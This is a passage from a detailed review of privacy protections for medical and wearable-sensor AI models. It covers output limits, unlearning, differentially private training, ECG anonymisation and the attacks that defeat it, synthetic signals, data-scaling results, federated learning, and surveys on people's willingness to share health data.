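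### Limits on outputs, queries and stored models

Some protections don't require changing how a model is trained. The simplest is to return only a label, such as "atrial fibrillation", without the model's confidence score. *A Comparison of Methods for Neural Network Aggregation* (2023) lists restricting a model's scores and avoiding overfitting among the measures that help against membership inference. Without the score, however, doctors can't tell a borderline result from a clear one.

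An attacker can also recover much of the hidden score by sending many altered copies of a recording and counting how often the label changes. If the label stays the same under heavy distortion, the model's confidence in it is high. This takes perhaps hundreds of queries instead of one, so hiding the score works best together with a limit on queries.

Limiting queries does little by itself. Lee and colleagues reconstructed ECGs from embeddings using 1,000 queries. A cap of 100 queries a day would stretch that attack to ten days, or fewer if the attacker opened several accounts. To run a membership attack on a model that returns scores, an attacker may need to submit only the target's recording. The maker can enforce a limit only if the model runs on the maker's own server.

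Encrypting the model file helps protect it from someone who only copies the device's storage. But the device must decrypt the file to use it, and one tool reused models from most of the popular Android apps it was tried on, despite encryption. A maker can keep the model in a trusted execution environment if the device's chip has one with enough memory.

### Removing a patient who withdraws

Machine unlearning is meant to turn a trained model into one equivalent to a model trained without the recordings of a patient who has withdrawn. The only sure method is to retrain from scratch without those recordings, which takes a lot of computation if patients withdraw every week.

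A design that needs less computation divides the contributors into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' answers. If 10,000 wearers are split into 20 equal groups, one person's withdrawal means retraining one model on the 499 others in that group. But if only five wearers have a particular rhythm, most of the models would be trained without an example of it. Other methods adjust the existing parameters to approximately cancel the patient's influence, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. If a membership attack no longer finds the patient, the attack may just be weak. Researchers are still working on how to check, and Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists a new framework from June 2026 for auditing unlearning.

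Federated learning makes it harder to remove a patient's data from a trained model. Subtracting the patient's old update isn't enough, because that update had already changed the model that other devices started from in every later round. Secure aggregation prevents even this subtraction, because it hides individual updates from the server.

Unlearning a patient's data can expose the patient it is meant to protect. Someone with both the old and new versions of the model can look for recordings on which they disagree, since only the old one was trained on that patient's data. The maker can make this comparison harder by removing several people at once and adding new data in the same update. But the maker can't recall the old version, which stays on any watch whose owner doesn't install the update and on the computer of anyone who copied it.

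## Trials of protections that add noise or alter the data

Unlearning is meant to remove a patient's influence from a finished model. Differentially private training keeps that influence small from the start by limiting how much any one recording can change the model and adding random noise to mask what remains. Other methods alter the recordings before anyone shares or trains on them.

### How noise enters training

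In ordinary training, the software averages the gradients from a batch of recordings and adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. Differentially private training replaces that average. Akyol and colleagues give the usual formula:

new average = (1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

Here gᵢ is the gradient from recording i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, B is the number of recordings in the batch and C is the maximum length allowed. Clipping shortens any longer gradient to length C. The noise for each parameter is drawn separately from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σC. The developer chooses σ, the noise multiplier.

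Suppose a model has two parameters, the cap C is 1, and three recordings give the gradients (0.6, 0.8), (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). Their lengths are 1, 5 and 0.5. Only (3, 4) exceeds the cap, so the software divides it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8). The three gradients now add up to (1.5, 1.2). With σ = 1, the random noise might be (−0.7, 0.4), which changes the sum to (0.8, 1.6). Dividing by three gives (0.27, 0.53), compared with (1.3, 1.47) in ordinary training.

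A large gradient usually comes from a recording that the model gets badly wrong, perhaps one with an unusual rhythm. In this example, clipping reduces that recording's influence to a fifth of what it would have been. Without this limit, no fixed amount of noise would be certain to hide the recording's influence.

The noise in the sum doesn't depend on the size of the batch. If σ stays the same, the average over 3,000 recordings is a thousand times less noisy than the average over three, so training on a large archive can tolerate the noise needed for privacy better than training on a small one. Small models also tolerate it better. Each parameter gets its own random draw of noise, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while each recording's gradient is at most C long. With 100 times as many parameters, the noise vector is about ten times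 as long.

Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and software called an accountant tracks the total. If every step used every recording, 100 steps would push the attacker's two curves ten times as far apart as one step would, and the developer would need ten times as much noise in each step to keep the same ε. Each step uses less of the budget if its batch is picked at random, because the attacker can't tell which steps used a particular recording. Developers usually choose ε and the number of steps first, then use the accountant to calculate σ, which sets the amount of noise.

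### Noise on the device or on the server

A server can add noise once, to the sum of all the updates, but contributors must then trust it with their unprotected updates. If each device adds its own noise, the server never receives an unprotected update, but the noise on each one must by itself be large enough to hide a recording. Independent random errors partly cancel when the updates are summed, so the total noise from K devices is √K times the noise from one. For ten hospitals, the sum contains about 3.2 times as much noise as a trusted server would have added, and for 10,000 watches, 100 times as much.

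Secure aggregation can remove most of this penalty. If the server sees only the sum, each of the 10,000 watches can add a hundredth of the noise, and the total noise will match what a trusted server would add. Akyol and colleagues and *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) both propose this as future work. However, all the watches must add their noise. If half of them drop out or don't add it, the total noise falls by about 30%, and so does the protection.

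### The Newcastle ECG trial

Akyol and colleagues at Newcastle University tested noise added by the participants. They divided 6,294 normal recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead ECGs, among ten simulated hospitals, which received between 27 and 2,045 recordings each. The models were autoencoders, which compress a recording and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal recordings should rebuild abnormal ones badly, so a large error is used to flag a recording as abnormal.

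Training took 50 rounds. The server was honest but curious, and without secure aggregation it could inspect every hospital's noisy update. The table gives the diagnostic AUC for a variational autoencoder, which compresses each recording into a range of possible values instead of fixed ones, and for a convolutional autoencoder.

| Privacy budget ε | Variational autoencoder | Convolutional autoencoder |
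|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.741 | 0.731 |
| 24 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| 8 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

Most of the loss in accuracy had already occurred at ε = 24, which guarantees almost no privacy. Lowering ε from 4 to 1 did not reduce accuracy further, because the models had already reached a floor. Akyol and colleagues think the noise drowned out the training signal, so the models rebuilt every recording as roughly the same average heartbeat. The results support this explanation, since two different designs had identical scores on every measure of accuracy at both ε = 4 and ε = 1. A model that has learned only the average heartbeat probably reveals little about anyone, but it also isn't very useful to a doctor.

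Compressing the model to fit a small device reduced diagnostic performance far less than the noise did. Storing the parameters as 8-bit numbers shrank the variational autoencoder from 8.3 to 3.9 megabytes and cut its processing time per recording on a Raspberry Pi 4 from 21.0 to 16.6 milliseconds. In a separate comparison at ε = 4, the diagnostic AUC was 0.619 before compression and 0.616 after it.

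The researchers recommend ε = 4 for clinical use, but their results don't support that choice. One of their reasons is that going below 4 brings no gain in AUC. More noise would hardly be expected to bring one, and what matters is that it brought almost no loss. In the table, ε = 1 gives the same AUC and a much stronger guarantee: at a 1% false-positive rate, it limits a membership attack to 2.7% of members instead of 55%. (The separate comparison puts ε = 4 slightly above the floor, at 0.619 against 0.610, but from only two training runs.)

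They also point out that lowering ε from 8 to 4 reduces the model's score by only about 0.02. For a hospital deciding whether to add noise at all, the relevant loss is 0.13, more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Their other reasons are that ECGs can identify people, so ε should be lower than the 8 to 16 common outside medicine, and that similar health studies use 4. These reasons support a low ε but not 4 in particular.

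The privacy guarantee covers each recording rather than each patient, and the researchers did not attack the models to see what they leaked. They also used no noise when training the version they recommend for devices, which has a diagnostic AUC of 0.787.

Even without noise, the model in this trial would work poorly as an alarm, because it flagged only 8.6% of abnormal recordings at the researchers' threshold. With noise at ε = 4, it flagged 7.3%, and false alarms on normal recordings rose from 0.8% to 2.4%. Akyol and colleagues report that noise did no catastrophic harm to the detection of any one type of heart disease. But the AUCs for all four types were just below 0.5, which is chance level, with or without noise, so detection could hardly have got worse.

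Those four figures, all below 0.5, also conflict with the overall AUC of 0.74. The researchers compared each type of disease with the same 1,407 normal recordings, so the overall AUC should be close to an average of the four. The paper's explanation, that such models detect abnormality in general and not particular diseases, doesn't account for the discrepancy.

### Models that learn from labelled diagnoses

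Akyol and colleagues argue that noise does less damage to supervised models, which learn from recordings with labelled diagnoses, because the labels give a stronger training signal. *Securing deep learning models with differential privacy for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Orabe, Vasankari and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage depends heavily on the model. At ε = 10, the average diagnostic AUC of a network with 8.81 million parameters fell from 0.90 to 0.79. That loss of 0.11 is about the same as the Newcastle autoencoder's at ε = 8. A transformer's AUC fell further, from 0.88 to 0.64.

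When Orabe and colleagues shrank the first network to 142,934 parameters, it reached 0.87 with noise, only 0.03 below its result without noise. By the square-root rule, this cut makes the noise vector about eight times shorter for the same σ, which probably explains much of the improvement. A watch needs a small model anyway, so here a smaller network suits both the device and privacy.

Some less common conditions had much larger losses than the average. AUC fell by at most 0.01 for the four most common conditions, but by 0.28 for one that made up 3.1% of the data and by 0.10 for another that made up 1.2%. Noise strong enough to hide any single recording can't be outweighed by only a few recordings. Rarity isn't the only cause, though, because the rarer of these two conditions lost less. Wearers with uncommon rhythms may therefore benefit least from a privately trained model, even though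 they most need a better one.

Some developers accept a weak privacy guarantee. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* reports a total ε of about 13.4 for a federated heart-risk model and calls this a "utility-prioritized" choice, because heavier noise might make the model miss critical risks. At that level, differential privacy sets no useful limit on membership attacks. The paper instead claims protection against reconstruction, which is more plausible because reconstruction is harder.

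Movement data shows a similar pattern. *GraMFedDHAR* (2025) trained models to recognise physiotherapy exercises such as bridging and pelvic tilts. At ε = 0.1, the noise erased fine detail, and the model mistook subtle exercises for dominant ones. At ε = 0.5, it still confused bridging with pelvic tilts. At ε = 1, most remaining errors were between exercises that look alike. These privacy budgets are much smaller than the ones that ruined the Newcastle models, but the tasks and data differ too much to conclude that movement data tolerates noise better than heart signals do.

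Fall detection is harder because falls are rare compared with ordinary movement. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (2026) proposes adapting the protection to the type of movement. If a scheme adds less noise to rare events, its stated ε must account for this, or the people who fell will have less protection than stated.

### Protecting the whole patient

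Noise can also protect contributors from wrong diagnoses. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, a follow-up to their audit of medical models, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is used on someone whose old records helped to train it. As in the audit, they trained 200 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients, but they trained only on earlier records and tested on the patients' later ones.

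Models trained on a patient's old records tended to predict the state of health shown in those records. They missed new conditions more often than models that hadn't been trained on those records, and looked more accurate than they really were when the patient's health hadn't changed. In an archive of ECGs from 1.8 million patients, Knolle and colleagues still detected an effect on some recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the simulation that produced them deliberately included many new conditions. A watch could be especially prone to this error, because its maker may train a model on customers' recordings and then run it on the same customers every day.

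Knolle and colleagues tested noise on two ECG archives. Protecting each recording at a privacy budget of ε = 1 reduced the changes in predictions, but a substantial share of recordings were still affected. Protecting each patient almost eliminated the changes. At every budget from 1 to 1,000, predictions changed significantly for at most two later recordings in one archive and none in the other.

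The patient-level result at ε = 1,000 is surprising because a budget that large provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. It did not hide membership in the smaller archive, where predictions still shifted on up to 74,070 training recordings, roughly half of the total. But these shifts rarely carried over to a patient's later recordings, so preventing these diagnostic errors may require much less noise than stopping a membership attack.

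Knolle and colleagues protected patients in the simplest way, by keeping only each person's latest training record, which discarded about 70% of the training recordings in both archives. Diagnostic AUC fell as the protection increased, but part of the fall came from the lost data, and they expect methods that keep several records per person to do better. They also warn that protection weakens if a patient appears twice under different identifiers, or if relatives have similar records. The first could happen when someone replaces a watch and opens a new account.

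### Noise against outside attackers

Researchers who test their own defence may use attacks that are too weak. In 2025, NIST ran a public exercise in which outside teams attacked the models. These models predicted the colour of soybean seed coats from genetic data, not health sensor data. Each record had 125,767 gene variants, and the participants had so few records that the models overfitted badly, which made them easier to attack.

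de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the winning approach to membership inference. The attacker was the server, working with one of the four participants. It trained seven different attacks on the models' output probabilities, then trained an eighth model to combine their results with the size of each model's error. For each of 73 test records, the attacker had to say which participant had trained on it, if any.

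| Protection | Records assigned correctly | Members found at a false-positive rate of at most 1% | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 39 of 73 | 6 of 13 | About 93% |
| ε = 200 | 28 of 73 | 4 of 13 | 80% to 85% |
| ε = 10 | 18 of 73 | 0 of 13 | 16% to 47% |

Guessing would have assigned about 19 records correctly. The noise at ε = 200 hindered the attack even though the mathematical guarantee at that level is worthless. It stopped a simpler attack completely at the 1% false-positive rate, so a developer who had tried only that one would have thought the model safe. (Without noise, the simpler attack had done better than the combined one, finding 12 of the 13 members.)

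At ε = 10, neither attack found anyone, but with only 13 members to find, the true detection rate could still be as high as 25%. The shared model had also failed to learn its task, doing no better than guessing among the four colours, which would be right about 25% of the time. As with the Newcastle autoencoders at their floor, it is hard to credit the noise with protecting members when the model may never have learned anything that would reveal them.

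The last column comes from separate simulations with fewer passes over the data in each round, so the table doesn't show the leakage and accuracy of the same models. The exercise tested no ε values between 10 and 200, where a usable compromise might lie. The organisers called ε = 10 "high privacy", while *GraMFedDHAR* calls ε = 1 weak, so a maker's claim of strong privacy means little without the ε value.

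### Altering signals before sharing them

Private training protects people from anyone who obtains the model, but a hospital that wants to share the recordings needs to change the signals, most directly by adding noise to every reading. According to *C-AAE* (2025), developers of activity-recognition systems commonly use Laplace noise, whose average size is 1/ε for a value that can vary by one unit.

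Adding noise this way works for a single number but not for a waveform. A ten-second, single-lead ECG sampled 250 times a second has 2,500 readings, which must share the privacy budget. With a total ε of 10, each reading gets 0.004, and the average noise is 250 times the full range of the signal. Gaussian noise can be smaller, but with δ at one in 100,000 its standard deviation would still be about 25 times the range. Either kind of noise would hide the heartbeats. Most methods for altering ECGs therefore give up the formal privacy guarantee and are designed to remove only what identifies the person.

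Researchers at the University of Kansas published one such method, PP-VAE, in 2026. It compresses an ECG with a variational autoencoder and uses adversarial training, in which one part learns to hide traits that another part tries to detect. HospiMedica International's *Privacy-Preserving AI Protects Sensitive Information in ECG Data* (2026) reports that the output could still be used to predict how well the heart pumps, whether its main chamber has thickened, and the risk of death within five years. The team trained PP-VAE on data from patients at its own medical centre and tested it on public datasets.

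Accounts differ on what PP-VAE hides. In *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms* (Lynch, 2026), Fairuz Shadmani Shishir, who led the study, describes the aim as reducing exposure of age, sex and demographic details. In the University of Kansas' *Protecting patient privacy using AI*, co-author Sumaiya Shomaji says the team tries to conceal everything related to a person's identity. These are different goals, because a heartbeat could reveal nothing about age or sex and still match only one person. Hiding age completely is also unrealistic for a method that preserves information about the risk of death, since that risk rises with age.

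*REAN* (Ki, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared PP-VAE with its own method and several others on recordings from 186 people. The table shows how often a fixed attack model identified the right person, and how well a fixed diagnostic model recognised arrhythmias, after each method was applied.

| Change to the ECG | Right person named | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 0.998 |
| Bell-curve noise on the whole signal | 5.8% | 0.616 |
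| Noise on the most identifying parts | 25.0% | 0.819 |
| PP-VAE | 0.4% | 0.639 |
| PrivECG | 96.6% | 0.998 |
| REAN | 0.0% | 0.999 |
| REAN, with an attacker who retrains on altered recordings | 88.6% | 0.999 |

In Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*, Wang, who worked on the linkage attack on public ECGs, recommends changing only the parts of the signal that identify people most. The third row tests a version of this common advice. Changing only those parts preserved more of the diagnosis than adding noise to the whole signal, but the attack still identified one person in four. Wang's group is working on subtler changes than plain noise.

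The comparison is unfair to PP-VAE on rhythm recognition, where it was bound to do badly because it outputs a single representative beat and wasn't designed to preserve rhythms. The comparison may also make PP-VAE look more private than it is. Its low identification rate may only mean that the attack model had not been trained on such altered signals, since Ki and colleagues retrained that model only for REAN.

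REAN uses a neural network to add a small change to each eight-second stretch of ECG. The network learns which changes make three fixed classifiers misjudge the person's identity, sex and age while a fourth still recognises the heart rhythm. Ki and colleagues argue that this avoids the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, because the changes that most affect identification are nearly at right angles to those that most affect diagnosis. They concede that two random changes to a signal of 2,000 readings would also be nearly at right angles, and rely on REAN's results as evidence.

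Those results show that REAN fools particular classifiers, but they don't show that it removes the identifying information. An attacker who retrained a classifier on a mixture with 20% altered recordings identified the right person 59% of the time, and one who used only altered recordings reached 88.6%. Even without retraining, the original sex classifier was right only 14% of the time on altered recordings, so an attacker could have inferred sex correctly 86% of the time by reversing its answers.

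Ki and colleagues regard the 88.6% as a worst case because the attacker needs altered recordings that are labeled with names. But anyone who can run the software can make these from ordinary named recordings. The Kansas team plans to release PP-VAE publicly, which would let attackers do the same, so PP-VAE needs the same test.

The diagnostic result for REAN is also optimistic. The AUC of 0.999 comes from the same classifier that guided REAN's training, and everyone in the test had contributed other recordings to that training. The altered signals have not been tested with a different diagnostic model or read by a cardiologist, and Ki and colleagues leave tests on new people to future work.

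### Synthetic signals

A hospital can share artificial recordings instead of altering real ones. Many researchers make these with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into signals and a discriminator tries to tell them from real recordings. The generator improves until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. Early hopes for this approach were high. Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) used the full title of their paper, *DeepFake electrocardiograms*, to announce that such signals would start to put an end to medicine's privacy problems. The review *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine* still describes synthetic signals as preserving the statistical character of real ones without revealing anyone's identity.

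A generator trained this way can still copy a real patient's ECG, because an exact copy would fool the discriminator perfectly and so isn't penalised. Knolle and colleagues cite research that extracted training data from diffusion models, another type of generator, and expect memorisation to affect many kinds of model beyond the diagnostic ones they tested. The risk is probably greatest for rare rhythms. If only one contributor has a particular rhythm, a generator can reproduce it realistically only by drawing on that person's recording, but if it leaves the rhythm out, the synthetic data won't help anyone detect it.

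Some systems described as generating synthetic ECGs actually convert each patient's recording into a new version, which an attacker can try to match to the patient. PrivECG does this with a generative adversarial network. In a test by Ki and colleagues, the attack identified the right person as often after the conversion as before it. The test came from a rival team and covered only one such system, but it shows that a generated ECG can still identify a patient.

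A hospital can test whether a generator of entirely new signals leaks patient data by keeping some patients out of the training set and measuring how closely the synthetic recordings resemble each group. If they are systematically closer to the patients used in training, the generator is leaking. An average can miss a few copied patients, so the hospital also has to check the closest individual matches. Training the generator with differential privacy provides a formal guarantee that covers every signal it produces. But the added noise will again most distort rhythms with few examples, which are often the ones developers wanted synthetic data to supply.

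## What pooled data gains, and what patients will accept

A manufacturer that adds noise to training or leaves recordings on the device gives up some accuracy. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on how much the extra data would have improved the model. If data from the millionth wearer barely improves the model, the manufacturer has little reason to collect it. Researchers can measure the improvement by training the same model on larger and larger samples.

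### From five thousand wearers to five million

Google ran the largest experiment of this kind. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SensorFM on more than two billion hours of data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. (The paper also gives the total as over a trillion minutes, which would be about 17 billion hours.) The model learned by filling in hidden parts of a day's readings, so training required no diagnoses. The researchers used its embeddings to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about separate volunteers, such as whether they had diabetes. The table gives the average AUC across these questions, which can be read like a diagnostic AUC, although some questions concern lifestyle.

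| People in the training data | Model with 100,000 parameters | 10 million parameters | 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
| 50,000 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.692 |
| 500,000 | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| 5 million | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.752 |

Adding data from more people did not improve the smallest model, which matters for devices that can run only small models. The largest model improved a great deal as the data grew to 500,000 people, but adding another 4.5 million people raised its AUC by only 0.006.

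Narayanswamy and colleagues enlarged the model and the data together and concluded that performance had not yet levelled off. Going from 10 million parameters and 500,000 people to 100 million parameters and 5 million people raised the AUC from 0.710 to 0.752. But the larger model already reached 0.746 with 500,000 people, so about six-sevenths of the gain came from the larger model. The extra people's data could still help privacy, because more noise can be added to a larger dataset for the same accuracy.

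SensorFM improved most over a model that had only demographic details on questions an employer or insurer might ask. It was much better at telling whether people had a job (an AUC of 0.912 against 0.637), smoked, had Medicaid or took medication for their mental health. For diagnosing cardiovascular disease, its AUC was 0.712 against 0.701, a difference that could be due to chance because only about 35 of the people tested had the diagnosis. The demographic model did better on prediabetes.

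The model works from one-minute summaries, such as average heart rate, which leave out the shape of each beat, so the table doesn't show how many people's data a maker needs to build a model that reads ECGs. The review *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) adds that earlier demonstrations of such scaling mostly used the same hardware worn in the same place.

The point at which more data stops helping much also depends on how the model learns. Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* that Google's previous model gained little beyond about 10 million hours of data. They suspected that their five-hour stretches were too short to be challenging, and SensorFM used whole days.

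Samsung got good results from far less data with a pulse model called xMAE. *Respecting Underlying Biosignal Structure*, by Zhou and Desai, describes how the model learned by reconstructing hidden parts of an ECG from a pulse signal recorded at the same time. Trained on about 9,400 hours of recordings from 2,400 people, it matched or beat several models trained on more data. The recordings came from intensive-care patients, according to *Physiology-Aware Masked Cross-Modal Reconstruction for Biosignal Representation Learning* (2026). These patients bore a privacy risk for the benefit of watch owners.

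### Diagnoses are worth more than hours

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, measured the value of labelled patients separately from the value of longer training. They trained over a hundred models on hospital waveforms and tested them on eight tasks, including predicting sepsis and kidney injury. This formula fitted the results:

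error = 1 / (2 + P^0.296 / (6,932 × N^−0.513 + 19.4 × D^−0.05))

In the formula, the error is 1 minus the diagnostic AUC, P is the number of labelled patients per task, N is the number of parameters and D is the hours of waveform processed in training. With 720 million parameters, 398,204 hours and 4,000 labelled patients, the formula gives a diagnostic AUC of 0.680. Doubling the hours raises the AUC to 0.684, while doubling the labelled patients raises it to 0.704.

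Patients whose data is labelled also give up the most privacy, because the developer holds their diagnosis as well as their waveform. Training for longer can reduce the number of labelled patients a developer needs. Li and colleagues' formula predicts that increasing training from 120,000 to 36.3 million hours of recordings cuts the number required for a given accuracy by 61%. Most of those hours were repeats, since the archive held only 398,204 hours and the longest run went through it about 91 times. Repetition requires no new recordings, but it may make the model more likely to memorise the existing ones.

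### More people or longer recordings

Adding a person to the training data exposes someone new, while adding hours from an existing contributor gives that person more influence on the model and makes it harder to protect that person's data as a whole.

Collecting data from more people or collecting more hours from each person often makes little difference to accuracy. Narayanswamy and colleagues (2024) found that fewer people with more hours each did about as well as more people with fewer hours, when the total hours were equal. *EDAPT* (2025) reports a similar result for brain signals. The main dataset in the 2024 study had only 50 hours per person, so it doesn't show that years of data from a few wearers could replace data from many people.

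In *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained five types of model on four EEG datasets. They likewise found that, for the same total amount of data, the split between number of people and recording time per person made only a limited difference. The exception was recognising imagined movements with the smallest total, where models trained on a few people with long recordings did worse than those trained on a balanced mix. When they increased the number of people and the recording time separately, extra time soon stopped helping. For classifying sleep stages, about 35 people with two to three hours each gave more than 85% of the achievable gain. They advise recruiting many people and recording each one briefly, which also suits privacy.

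Sharing old recordings is an especially poor trade-off, because they add little to predictions but can still identify people. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) used home sensors to track movement, sleep and other behaviour for up to 2.7 years in 57 single-person homes and 44 shared ones. They tested how much 20 days of a person's history improved predictions of the next five days, beyond what the person's usual behaviour would predict. Older 20-day stretches provided 84% to 98% less of this added predictive information than the most recent one. Yet among roughly 55 people living alone, a classifier still identified the right person about 63% of the time from data 180 days old, almost as often as from recent data.

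A maker could therefore delete much old behavioural data without making predictions about the present much worse. The argument is weaker for heart rhythms, since a single recording of a rare arrhythmia may stay useful for years.

Some training methods make the identity problem worse. In *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023) trained Apple's pulse and ECG models on data from about 141,000 volunteers. The models learned to give similar embeddings to different recordings from the same person, which raised the pulse model's AUC for predicting sex from 0.870 to 0.993. Mahmood and colleagues found that, as records grow longer, this kind of training suppresses information about changes in a person's life, while identity remains easy to detect. They restored that information by also training the model to distinguish different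 periods of one person's life.

### What survives when recordings stay where they are

Jimenez Gutierrez, Hassan and colleagues (2022) reported that federated models for classifying arrhythmias from ECGs performed comparably to models trained on the pooled recordings. The recordings came from 43,059 patients in six hospital systems and four countries (*Application of federated learning techniques for arrhythmia classification using 12-lead ECG signals*).

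To see how much of the benefit of pooling survives, one also needs to know how well each site does alone. The surviving share is then:

(federated − local) / (pooled − local)

Newer studies report very different results. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared the three methods across 25 centres. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) compared them on dental X-rays from eight sites, and *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* compared them on five intensive-care databases. The table gives the diagnostic or predictive AUCs from each study.

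| Task | Local (average) | Federated | Pooled | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction, 25 centres | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.872 | All |
| Dental X-rays, 8 sites | 0.672 | 0.757 | 0.831 | About half |
| Coming off a ventilator, 5 databases | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | None |

The last row is the least certain because the pooled figure comes from one combined test, while the other two figures are averages across databases. Even so, the federated model did slightly worse on average than the hospitals' own models.

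Two studies of intensive care also differ on how much pooling data improves on federated learning. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), pooled training reached an AUC of 0.929 and the best federated method 0.897. In *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning* (2025), the federated model came close to the pooled one and beat the local model in every unit. Among sepsis cases that only one type of model caught, the federated model caught twice as many as the local models.

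Sharing between institutions sometimes improves a model very little. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) trained models at three institutions, and federated averaging changed the AUC by between −0.008 and +0.001 compared with training on all the local data. The paper attributes this mainly to poor transfer between sites. Another method of combining the updates performed worse than pooled training by 0.13 to 0.17, so a poor choice of method can lower performance by far more than sharing would have raised it.

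Sites with little data usually gain the most. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* measured an angle at the base of the spine on X-rays. At one hospital with few images, federated training cut the average error from 16.5 to 6.9 degrees, about as much as pooling the images did. At a hospital with many images, the error fell only from 5.9 to 5.1 degrees.

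A single wearer's device is the extreme case of a small site. *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding* (2026) tested models that work out speech from the electrical activity of muscles. After calibration on the new user's own data, a model first trained on one other person got 74.4% of characters wrong. With 26 other people, the error fell to 21.7% and had not levelled off. Most of the improvement came between 5 and 15 people, and a study could recruit and pay a group that small.

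These gains were measured without any noise added for privacy. The 25 centres gained 0.027 from sharing, while adding noise lowered one ECG model's performance by 0.11, so a hospital that needs a formal privacy guarantee could end up with a worse model than it would have trained alone.

### Who gains from more data

The health data a device maker collects reflects who its customers are. Apple trained a model of daily behaviour on data from 162,000 volunteers. According to *OpenMHC* (2026), they were 62% male and 79.1% White, with an average age of about 41. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the model, acknowledges that women, older adults and ethnic minorities are under-represented. By contrast, 58.6% of the five million people in Google's dataset are women.

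Collecting more recordings doesn't by itself show whether a model works for everyone. SensorFM's training data included 104,315 people aged 80 or over, but only 19 of the 13,985 volunteers in its health tests were in that age group. Google did not collect ethnicity for the training data, so it can't check directly how well the data covers different skin tones, which matter because the pulse sensor shines light through the skin. About 4% of the test volunteers were Black. If they were spread evenly across the studies, the test for cardiovascular disease would have included one or two Black people with the diagnosis. Narayanswamy and colleagues call for targeted recruitment and separate validation for subgroups.

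Shared training can narrow gaps between hospitals. Of the 25 centres, 24 improved, and the standard deviation of their AUCs fell from 0.029 to 0.020. But this doesn't show that gaps between groups of patients narrowed, because a hospital's average can rise while its patients with a rare rhythm still get wrong answers.

Drawing data from more varied sources may improve a model more than adding hours of recordings. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), an EEG model trained on about 24,800 hours had an average score of 57.15% after fine-tuning. Doubling the hours gave 57.07%, although results on a simpler test of the model's embeddings did improve. The version trained on fewer hours also beat other models trained on 61,415 hours, and the paper suggests this may be because its data came from a wider range of sources.

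A watch maker may therefore gain less from the data of another million typical customers than from the data of a few hundred people for whom its model works poorly. Those people may also be the most exposed to membership attacks.

New hardware is another reason to collect data selectively. Narayanswamy and colleagues warn that SensorFM would probably need adapting to work on other makers' devices. Adapting it would require some recordings from each new sensor, which a maker could get from volunteers without collecting data from every customer indefinitely.

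### What people say they will share

People's willingness to share health data depends heavily on who receives it. *Sharing health data for research purposes* reports a June 2022 telephone survey that asked 1,308 adults in Germany which organisations they would allow to use anonymised health data for research. The shares who would allow it were 91% for German universities, 86% for government health agencies, 51% for universities worldwide and about 30% for drug companies.

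Another German survey, *Health data sharing in Germany*, found much less willingness to share. 43% would share with public research institutions and 29% with private ones, while 66% were unwilling to share with technology companies. The difference may come partly from the questions, because the telephone survey specified anonymised data, while this one asked about personal health data and counted undecided people separately. In both surveys, people were far less willing to share with commercial recipients than with public ones.

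The same preference appears for data from wearables. The review *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* describes a 2020 Swedish survey of about 85 mostly young people, which covered steps, heart rate and location. Of the respondents, 75% were comfortable sharing with doctors, 71% with universities or research centres and 11% with a private company. In *Assessment of ownership of smart devices and the acceptability of digital health*, 82% said they would or might share activity data with researchers. People were more willing to share workout data than sleep data.

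These answers are a poor guide to whether people would let a company train a commercial model on their data. The US survey behind *Determinants of Willingness to Share Wearable Health Data with Health Care Providers* asks wearable users, yes or no, whether they would share the data with their health care provider. Someone could easily agree to that but refuse to share it with the device's maker. Only 28.1% of the people approached took part, and those who didn't may also be less willing to share data.

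*Acceptance of Digital Health Technologies in Palliative Care Patients* covers AI, but includes only 27 patients. Fifteen would share wearable data with a hypothetical algorithm that supports medical decisions, and 24 would share their medical records with it. These answers concern using AI in care, which might benefit the patients themselves, rather than training it to help others.

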